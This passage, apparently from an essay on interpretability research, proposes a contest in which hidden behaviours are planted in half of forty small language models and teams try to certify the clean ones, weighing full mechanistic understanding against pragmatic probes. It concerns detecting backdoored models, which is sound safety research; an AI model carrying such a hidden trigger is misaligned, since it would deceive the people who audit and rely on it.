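Supporters of complete understanding most need an example where it does something that detectors can't. Organisers could take 40 small language models, plant in half of them a behaviour that no ordinary input triggers, and ask teams to identify the clean ones. They would have to withhold the unmodified originals so that teams couldn't compare the weights. If a team that had explained whole models could reliably certify the clean ones, while teams using probes and prompts did little better than guessing, the argument from absence would have practical force. The result would mean more if the work needed per model grew slowly with model size.

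Readable neurons would reduce the work involved. Cammarata expects AI agents to study a network's own neurons and circuits at scale, without first training a second model to untangle them. But a list of what each neuron does would pass this test only if researchers could also use it to predict what neurons do together.

A proxy that held up over time would support the pragmatic side. Researchers could rank their methods on planted behaviours in today's models, publish the ranking, and see which methods best explain real incidents in later models. Investigators could confirm a proposed cause by removing it and checking that the behaviour stopped. If simple methods stayed near the top from one generation of models to the next, the team at Google DeepMind would have good grounds for leaving most of the network unexplained. If the order kept changing, researchers could infer little about the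 next model from success on a proxy, and Gao's case for knowledge that outlasts any one model would be stronger.
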